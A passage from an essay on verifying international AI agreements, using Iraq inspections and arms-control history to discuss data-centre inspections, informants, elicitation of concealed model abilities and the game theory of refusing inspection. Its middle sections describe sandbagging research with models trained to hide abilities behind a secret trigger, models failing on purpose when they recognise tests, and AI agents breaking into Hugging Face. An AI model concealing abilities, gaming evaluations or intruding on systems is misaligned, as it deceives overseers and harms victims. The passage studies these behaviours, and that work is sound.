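But inspectors could not resolve the old questions about Iraq's weapons, some of which UNMOVIC had taken from UNSCOM's 1999 report. Iraq said, for example, that it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and that their contents would have decayed by then. UNSCOM had opened a dozen similar shells and found the agent still 94% to 97% pure. Another document suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, so thousands might be left.

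Iraq had caused this problem itself by secretly destroying much of its arsenal in 1991, without the international supervision that the Security Council required, to hide how much it had owned. UNSCOM (1998) reported that Iraq later moved, removed and planted pieces of the destroyed weapons, though some of Iraq's other accounts proved correct. When Iraq needed evidence of the destruction in 2003, it offered to test the soil where it had poured away anthrax and chemicals. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure the quantities.

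The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The CIA's later review of its mistakes, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), attributes them to analysts' failure to see events from Iraq's point of view. According to a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did conclude that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons. Suspicion of his intentions was therefore reasonable, even though he had no hidden stockpile.

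An owner of AI chips could have the same problem. Suppose a company scraps 20,000 old chips three years before an agreement and doesn't keep their serial numbers. Surprise visits wouldn't find the chips, and even with full cooperation the company couldn't prove that it had shredded them. Inspectors would therefore have to start confirming that scrapped chips are destroyed well before an agreement limits anything else.

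### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Three-quarters of the convention's executive council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member has ever made such a demand.

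The inspected state must get at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, and it has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. Even with the minimum notice, it can therefore have five days' warning of a "short-notice" inspection. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It may cover equipment and papers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that they are unrelated to any violation. Nerve agents leave residues in drains and walls that are hard to remove in five days, so the delay matters less for them than it would for something that fits in a lorry.

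Governments don't have to explain why they haven't asked for an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The accuser has to say what it suspects and where, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state is cleared and the accuser is embarrassed, and it may face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites. It also has quieter options, such as asking for clarification. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of violating the convention without demanding an inspection of any of them, so even a government confident of its accusation apparently sees more risk than benefit in an inspection.

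One way around this is to allow inspections without an accusation. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, starting at 20, and neither had to justify using them. The treaty allowed these inspections only at listed sites, but an AI agreement would need a quota that covered unlisted ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under IAEA inspection, which led governments to accept new rules, called Additional Protocols, under which inspectors visit suspect sites much more often. Baker recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that can be strengthened quickly once there is the political will.

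### Three inspections or seven

Someone would have to set the size of such a quota. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, down from about 20 a few years earlier, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Each figure was a judgment about how much doubt and how much spying a government would accept. Neither came from a seismologist, according to a War on the Rocks article on the lessons for AI.

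Arithmetic could not have settled the dispute over the number of visits. If there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a bomb, three visits chosen at random would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. Better seismographs would have raised both figures, but neither side could calculate when it ought to feel safe. Other disputes remained, including how the visits would work. The treaty signed that August left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years.

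Governments negotiating an AI agreement would face the same bargaining over how many undeclared sites each side could inspect in a year. A government that fears espionage would ask for few inspections, while one that fears a covert project would ask for many. They would probably treat their disagreement over the number as a technical matter.

### A short-notice visit to a data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check serial numbers against a register and see how the machines were connected. An unregistered chip would be the closest equivalent to the calutrons that inspectors caught Iraq moving by lorry in 1991. Finding out what the chips had been doing would be harder, because an operator can stop a job in seconds, leaving the machines idle but still warm. If the model is encrypted, deleting the key makes it unreadable almost at once.

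Removing chips takes longer than removing evidence of their use. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg. Suppose one worker can unplug a server and load it onto a lorry in an hour, and a site with 100,000 chips has 200 workers available around the clock.

| Warning | Chips removed | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| 12 hours | 19,200 | 19% |
| 24 hours | 38,400 | 38% |
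| 5 days (the slowest chemical weapons timetable) | 100,000, after about 63 hours | 100% |

The full load would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and need at least 80 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, so anyone watching the roads should notice. But a site with 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, which 20 workers could remove in a little over six hours with a few lorries. The chemical weapons timetable would therefore be far too slow for AI. For small sites, inspectors would need to be at the exits before the owner learned they were coming. An emptied building would still have its cooling plant and power connection, but those prove only that it could have held a data centre.

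Moving chips or switching them off is itself a reaction, and an agreement could make it more informative than Iraq's reaction was. The agreement could impose a freeze that forbids anyone to remove equipment, cut the power or delete logs once inspectors arrive, and it could tell operators in advance which secrets they may cover. War on the Rocks notes that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Honest operators will therefore want to cover a lot, and the freeze would distinguish this from destroying evidence. It would work only if breaking it carried the same penalty as hiding chips. Otherwise a hider would wipe everything and accept the smaller punishment.

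The verifier could also try the full Shake the Tree method, visiting one site while watching others for a reaction. This would probably work less well than in Iraq. The Iraqis were moving documents and equipment between hiding places and had to keep reacting because UNSCOM kept arriving at places connected to them. The owner of a separate, unsuspected warehouse need not react when inspectors visit a site 500 km away. The method is more promising when a covert project depends on declared sites for staff, spare parts or data.

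*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants for properties, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find a paper trail even if the chips are gone. The paper also proposes protecting the search from tip-offs. That is difficult when the host government is the suspect, as Iraq's traffic police showed, because inspectors have to cross its border and drive on its roads.

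Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. Political consent would be harder to get. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, looks for ways to turn shared AI commitments into claims that the two countries can check. It concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both still need research, testing and talks with the authorities.

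### People who talk

A small covert project may have no site worth inspecting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. The paper lists eight mechanisms against covert projects, roughly in order of priority: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known suspects, intelligence gathering on unknown suspects, interviews, warrants and inspections, public orders from leaders that nobody may take part in secret work, lie detection, and sting operations.

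The Iraqi record supports that order. A defector's information led Kay to the documents in 1991, and Kamel's defection in 1995 revealed more than four years of inspections had. Informants also take risks. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. To protect informants, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes anonymous channels and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. It also proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

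A treaty might have no fines to share with informants, but it could pay them a portion of the value of the chips they reveal. At an illustrative $20,000 per chip, a hidden stockpile of 500,000 would be worth $10 billion, and a 10% reward would be $1 billion. Even a technician who distrusts the promise of asylum might consider informing for that much.

The effect of rewards depends on how many people know about the project. If each has a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks is about 10% for a project of 20 people and 63% for one of 200. If rewards double each person's chance to 1%, these figures rise to 18% and 87%. A state would respond by choosing people whose families it can threaten and telling most of them very little, so the real chances could be much lower.

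Rewards also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the engineer's claims to the Security Council, but the laboratories didn't exist. Kamel had told UN interviewers in 1995 that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, which was largely true but did little to convince anyone. When an informant tells inspectors where something is hidden, they can check whether it is there, but when he says there is nothing to find, they have only his word. A reward scheme would work best if it paid only for chips or documents that inspectors can recover.

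Interviews have a similar weakness, because witnesses may be afraid. Before the 2003 war the Security Council authorised inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad so the scientists could talk freely. The inspectors never used the power, and many scientists would speak only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but that would silence the people who know about a state-run project. According to the paper, polygraphs are unproven and could at most indicate where to look further.

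Sting operations come closest to forcing exposure, though the paper puts them last. Agents posing as a covert project could offer to rent unregistered chips or hire researchers, and see who accepts. A broker with a hidden stock of chips might respond. A state that keeps its chips for its own use has no reason to, but its suppliers might. A few publicised stings would make every such offer look like a trap.

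All of these methods become weaker if AI already does much or all of the research when an agreement begins, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts. If five people know the secret instead of 200, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year falls from 63% to about 2.5%, under the same assumptions.

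## Can a hidden AI capability be made to show itself?

An informant may know that a secret model exists without knowing what it can do. Finding out its abilities takes access to the model, and how hard that is depends on what the owner is hiding. Some owners keep the model's existence secret, some admit it exists but understate its abilities, and some describe its abilities openly but let almost nobody use it. AI companies did the last of these several times in 2026, while the evidence on understated abilities comes mostly from laboratory exercises.

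### Models that nobody outside has heard of

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests an indirect check for models that testers don't know about. Inspectors would test the models they can get and treat an unexplained jump in ability as a sign that somebody has broken the agreement. This fails if a state develops its models entirely in secret, because inspectors would have nothing to test. Even with access, nobody can reliably predict how good a model should be from the resources that went into it, so a surprising score could only prompt an investigation.

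Companies with well-known products also have models that outsiders don't know about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. Its report covers three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic told METR about these models and supplied the names "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4", which METR understands are not the ones Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic had left one out, METR would have had to discover it from other records.

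Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the company's progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate, which included the unreleased models, was 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and no lasting acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the gap between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Public models gave a fair idea of how fast Anthropic was improving, but not of what its best model could do.

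### Abilities that the owner describes but doesn't share

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted who could use it, so most outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of what it could do. In June, Dario Amodei wrote that the model proved AI models were "now tools of global and national strategic consequence". He used the model to argue for mandatory testing by outside organisations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

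METR did test an early version. It estimated that the model could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Even with access, METR could establish only this lower bound, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Outsiders can check these proofs without trusting OpenAI or the model, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

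A correct proof shows that someone or something could produce it, but not how much computing or human help it took or how often the model fails. A total of 722 successes would be a 72% success rate if the model had attempted 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if it had attempted 100,000. The proofs are also weak evidence of whether the same model could break into a computer network, an ability that another government would worry about more.

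### Recovering an ability that a model conceals

Besides prompting and retraining, elicitation can mean giving a model better tools or more attempts, which matters even when nobody is hiding anything. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will usually fail a single attempt and appear unable to solve it, but it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams of researchers against each other to see whether elicitation works on a model that conceals its ability. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could on certain tests unless they received a secret signal, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the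 red team tried to make them look suspicious, for example by training one to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

The blue team had to work out which models were concealing an ability. It had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, then 80 more in which it could also train them. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be concealing an ability.

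| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealing, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealing, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

An answer counted as correct if the team gave a concealing model at least a 90% probability of concealing, or an honest model at most 50%. In the first round, the team got one of the five models right. It caught Oak but accused all three honest models, and it wrote that it was confident that only Cedar, the other concealing model, was fit to release. In the second round it got two right, catching Cedar and clearing Maple but missing Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, which later analysis suggests would have exposed it.

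The most successful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing. This restored the full ability of every concealing model. But it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove concealment. If one model in 20 were concealing an ability, and the training improved all of those and 30% of the honest ones, only about 15% of the models that improved would be concealing anything.

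Inspectors may not need to know whether a model was hiding its ability. If an agreement limits what models can do, inspectors could train every model in this way and apply the limit to the higher of its scores before and after training. The owner might object that the training taught the model something new, but one worked answer teaches very little, and anyone who stole the model could train it the same way.

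The method requires inspectors to guess which ability is hidden. Training on other kinds of task did not recover the concealed abilities in this exercise, although Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that it sometimes could. Inspectors also need correct answers to train the model on. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, which would be impossible if the model under test were the best in the world.

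Other evidence also favours training over questioning. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that careful prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a programming task with their most resistant model. Taylor and colleagues are cautious about their own success. They studied ten models with one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate, and they suspect that a model underperforming for its own reasons would be harder to unlock than one researchers had trained to underperform.

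A simpler option for a dishonest owner is to give inspectors a weaker model. Inspectors could compare a hash of the model they tested with a hash of the one running in the owner's declared data centres. That would catch the swap if the better model runs there, but not if it runs only on hidden chips.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Similarly, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

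Deliberate failure can greatly lower a model's test score. If a model can complete a dangerous task 60% of the time but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, it will score 12% if it recognises 80% of tests. A later version that recognises 99% will score 0.6% and appear safer, although its ability has not changed.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use, but it is hard to write a realistic request to attack a power grid. They can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, this gave better evidence than reading the answers, but the odd habits the red team had added caused false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust the method enough to rely on it. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure that results apply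 much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Examining what a model does in real use is the closest equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. If the owner hasn't released the model, most of the useful records are inside the company.

### Testing from outside and from inside

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". An outside tester typically receives a model shortly before release and reports how it performed. An evaluator inside the company could also watch the model being trained, question staff and investigate how the company uses the model internally, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

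The companies have since offered different terms. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*; Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The terms for a six-person team from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, are the most detailed. The table compares these two arrangements with ordinary outside testing.

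| | Outside tester | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Those the company submits | Selected models, including versions saved during training | Access through internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Staff | Usually those the company assigns | Pre-approved staff, and others with OpenAI's involvement | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
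| Main limits | Little access to training or internal use | OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |

An evaluator with wide access might find a model the company had not mentioned. It could check whether the known training runs account for the chips' time, as inspectors would in a declared data centre. Apollo would find this much harder, because it sees only the models and records OpenAI selects.

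Apollo would also find it hard to follow up a hint from an employee. If staff who lack OpenAI's approval contact its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

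Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

METR's earlier study of Anthropic, separate from its current placement there, shows what an insider can learn. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its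 July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside testers could hardly have reached these conclusions without the internal data.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument, since publishing the details could increase the danger METR was measuring. But a rival government would see no more of the evidence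 than the public does, and would have to rely on an evaluator that the company had chosen.

Under an international agreement, both governments would need to choose or approve the evaluators and see the evidence behind their findings. Evaluators would also need to stay for a long time. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside investigators had only six days on site. They relied on other AI agents for much of the analysis, although they considered those agents less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

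The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them, so a plant's owner can't choose its inspector or cancel the arrangement. AI inspectors with the same independence could still watch only the laboratories they knew about.

### Prizes and crises

Companies sometimes reveal an ability long before they release the model, because they want customers, investors and recruits to know about it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and said it didn't plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Neither company had to enter, but each had good reason to show that it was keeping up with competitors.

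A verifier could offer prizes for the abilities that worry it most. A model's owner would enter if the money and publicity were worth more than the secret, so a contest would tend to draw out the abilities that are least worth hiding. A million dollars might persuade a company to reveal that its model can prove a famous theorem, but it would not persuade a government to reveal that its model can break into a rival's military networks. A government could also enter a weaker model to appear behind.

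A crisis gives the owner of a hidden ability a stronger reason to use it, but the owner can often disguise the source of its success. During the Second World War, Britain read encrypted German messages that revealed when supply ships would cross the Mediterranean. It sent reconnaissance aircraft over many of the ships before attacking, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. The codebreaking influenced the war for years, and most of the public learned of it only in the 1970s. A government could similarly hide its use of an AI model to analyse intelligence or plan operations, and its opponents would see only that it was making unusually good decisions.

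### What a cyberattack reveals

A cyberattack usually leaves more evidence, because the victim may recover the attacker's code. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, exploited four software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010 and studied its code, and the flaws lost much of their value as companies fixed them. Experts inferred from the code that a state was probably responsible. Journalists later attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, based on interviews with officials.

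If an AI model had found the four flaws the worm used, the worm would not have shown that. An attack shows that the attacker had at least the ability needed to carry it out. The victim can fix the flaws used in the attack, but the attacker can still find others.

The Hugging Face attack revealed much more, but mainly because OpenAI investigated its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Outside investigators later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These details came from inside OpenAI, and a government that found similar records on its own computers could keep them secret.

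A victim could still suspect AI from the speed and scale of an attack, since few organisations could assemble 700 skilled hackers. To hide its model, an attacker could run fewer copies and slow them to the pace of a human team. It would lose some of the model's advantage, but the victim would have little reason to suspect AI.

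## Would a government reveal what it has, or refuse and hide it better?

A government under suspicion can open its sites to inspectors, refuse, or hide its chips and models more carefully before letting inspectors in. The choice depends on what it loses by revealing its secrets and how others respond if it refuses. Researchers have studied similar problems for decades, mostly involving weapons. Their work implies that governments with nothing forbidden to hide often have good reasons to refuse too, which makes verification harder.

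### Why a government's word counts for little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both.

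If the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no settlement both would accept. If A thinks its chance is 80%, it will hold out for at least 70. If B thinks A's chance is 50%, it will offer at most 60. They could compare what they know, but a stronger state gets more land, so A would claim 80% even if it didn't believe it, and B has no reason to take the claim seriously.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians by explaining its plans, because the plans relied on surprise.

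A declaration of AI chips has the same weakness, and the terms of the agreement affect how a government will lie. If each side may keep a share of what it declares, a government gains by exaggerating. If each side must cut to the same level, it gains by leaving chips out. A challenge test can expose exaggeration but not omissions, and an agreement to limit AI would mostly give governments a reason to leave chips out.

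### Showing a secret weapon, or letting others guess

Sometimes a government wants its rivals to know what it has, because a secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. But once the enemy knows, it can start working on a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long study secret military capabilities in peacetime, with cases from the Cold War. They argue that the decision depends on how well the enemy could respond and on whether the state has another way of doing the same job. A state with several ways of tracking submarines can reveal one and rely on the others if the enemy counters it.

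As a rough illustration, let *W* be the wartime value of the secret and *c* the chance that revealing it leads the enemy to an effective countermeasure. Revealing it is worthwhile if the gain in deterrence is greater than *c* × *W*. With *W* at 10, the gain has to exceed 8 if the enemy would probably find a countermeasure (*c* at 80%), but only 1 if the enemy could do little about it (*c* at 10%). Having a substitute lowers *W*, and so lowers the gain needed to justify revealing the secret.

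Governments and companies announce enormous data centres because a rival can do little to counter one except build its own. A government has reason to hide an AI model that finds flaws in a rival's networks, because the rival could respond by fixing the flaws or disconnecting the networks. Under an agreement, revealing undeclared chips would also bring punishment, so a government would reveal them voluntarily only for an unusually large gain, such as deterring an attack it thought was imminent.

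Other governments prefer to keep everybody guessing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a big power facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. If the big power would gain 6 by attacking an unarmed opponent and lose 10 by attacking an armed one (illustrative numbers, not the paper's), it should attack only when it thinks the chance that its opponent is armed is below 37.5%. An unarmed small power is therefore safe if the big power puts that chance at 40%, and an inspection that proved it unarmed would end its protection.

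Ambiguity about whether a state has weapons can substitute for having them, so a rule that forced every unarmed state to reveal that it has none could push some of them to arm. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to look strong to Iran, which partly explains why he was so evasive about weapons he no longer had. A government that had fallen behind in AI might likewise be happy for its rivals to suspect it of having a secret model. A verifier who took its refusal to disclose as proof of a covert project would draw the false conclusion the government wanted.

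This carries over only partly to an AI race, where rivals who suspect a secret project have a reason to speed up. The suspicion that protects a weak state from attack may therefore also leave it further behind.

### Access that also exposes weaknesses

A state that wants to prove its honesty may still refuse monitoring because it could help an enemy attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why states seldom agree to stop arms races, even though the races waste money on both sides. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating but not so much that it helps an enemy plan an attack, and that often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together, these arms races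 account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology can make the trade-off worse. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to tell them apart. If it is integrated throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors who get closer see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Arms control is hardest when a technology has both features.

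Missiles in silos are relatively easy to verify because they sit in fixed places, look like nothing else and can be counted from orbit. Biotechnology is much harder. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. It places large AI clusters between the two. Like silos, they are big industrial installations, but a cluster training a model for a chatbot looks much the same from outside as one training a model for a weapon.

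A verifier can learn a lot from data that look harmless. War on the Rocks notes that a series of compliance reports can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages can show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a bare statement of compliance, combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications, may reveal when the next model is due. The inspected government must also consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data the rival has stored. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating but also increases what they learn by accident.

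War on the Rocks therefore proposes that an agreement should make the evidence of compliance separable from everything else and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. The recording devices and proofs described earlier are attempts at this. The article describes their effectiveness against a hostile state as conjecture.

Honest governments do refuse access for these reasons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention allows no refusal. Critics said the law weakened the treaty, but few took it as evidence of a hidden chemical arsenal.

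### When a refusal identifies the hider

A model made up for illustration shows when a refusal is informative. Suppose any state loses *s* from an inspection, through exposed secrets, and *r* from refusing one, through sanctions, lost trade and suspicion. A state with a hidden stockpile that lets inspectors in also has a probability *d* of being caught, and would then lose *L*.

- An honest state accepts if *s* < *r*.
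- A hider accepts if *s* + *dL* < *r*.

Only a hider refuses when *r* is between *s* and *s* + *dL*. If *s* = 2, *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 10, that range is 2 to 7.

| Cost of refusing | Honest state | Hider | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |
| Between 2 and 7 | Accepts | Refuses | Any state that refuses is hiding something |
| Above 7 | Accepts | Accepts | Inspectors catch half the hiders |

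Suppose 20 of 100 suspected states are hiding chips. If the penalty for refusing inspection is 1, all 100 refuse, and the verifier still puts the chance that any one of them is hiding chips at 20%. If the penalty is 6, the 80 honest states accept inspection and the 20 hiders refuse. If it is 8, all 100 accept, inspectors find chips in 10 states, and the other 90 pass. Ten of those 90 are hiders, so a state that has passed still has an 11% chance of hiding chips.

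Raising the penalty from 6 to 8 therefore halves the number of hiders that the verifier identifies, from 20 to 10. But at 6 the verifier learns only who the hiders are, while at 8 it gets the chips of those it catches. A verifier that wants to know whom to distrust would choose the lower penalty, and one that wants to shut projects down might choose the higher.

The verifier doesn't fully control the penalty for refusing, because part of it is the suspicion that refusing causes. Let the penalty be *r* = 1 + 4*q*, where *q* is how likely others think it is that a refusing state is a hider. If every state refuses, *q* is 20% and *r* is 1.8, which is less than the harm of 2 from an inspection, so honest states keep refusing. If honest states accept, anyone who refuses must be a hider, so *q* is 100%, *r* is 5, and honest states keep accepting. The same secrets and sanctions can therefore lead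 to either result, depending on what states are used to. Early inspections that honest states find tolerable could do more to get states to accept inspection than a harsh penalty announced later.

States also differ in how much they would lose from an inspection. If some honest states would lose 2 and others 6, the penalty *r* has to be above 6 for all of them to accept, and below 7 for every hider to refuse. If some would lose 8, no penalty can do both. In general, the largest and smallest losses have to differ by less than *dL*. Tools that limit what a verifier learns help by narrowing this difference and by lowering *s*. With *s* at 0.5 for everyone, a penalty of 1 would be enough to separate honest states from hiders.

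The hardest case is a stockpile whose location is unknown. An inspection of the declared sites has little chance of finding it, so *d* may be 5% rather than 50%. The range of penalties in which a refusal identifies a hider then shrinks from 2–7 to 2–2.5. No verifier could set a penalty that precisely, especially one that has to guess *s* and *L*. If the penalty is above that range, the hider lets the inspectors in and passes 95% of the time.

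A hider can also create this situation by hiding better. Suppose moving its chips to a safer place means a loss of 1 but cuts the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%. If it then accepts an inspection, it loses 2 from revealing its secrets, 1 from the move and 1 in expected punishment, for a total of 4. If the penalty for refusing is 6, the hider will move the chips, accept the inspection and probably get a clean report. If it couldn't move the chips, accepting would mean an expected loss of 7, so it would refuse and expose itself.

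A verifier needs to make hiding and refusing unattractive at the same time. Timing matters too, because an owner who gets two years' notice of inspections has time to compare hiding places, while one who has to decide within a day may have no better option than refusing.

### Threats to sabotage secret projects

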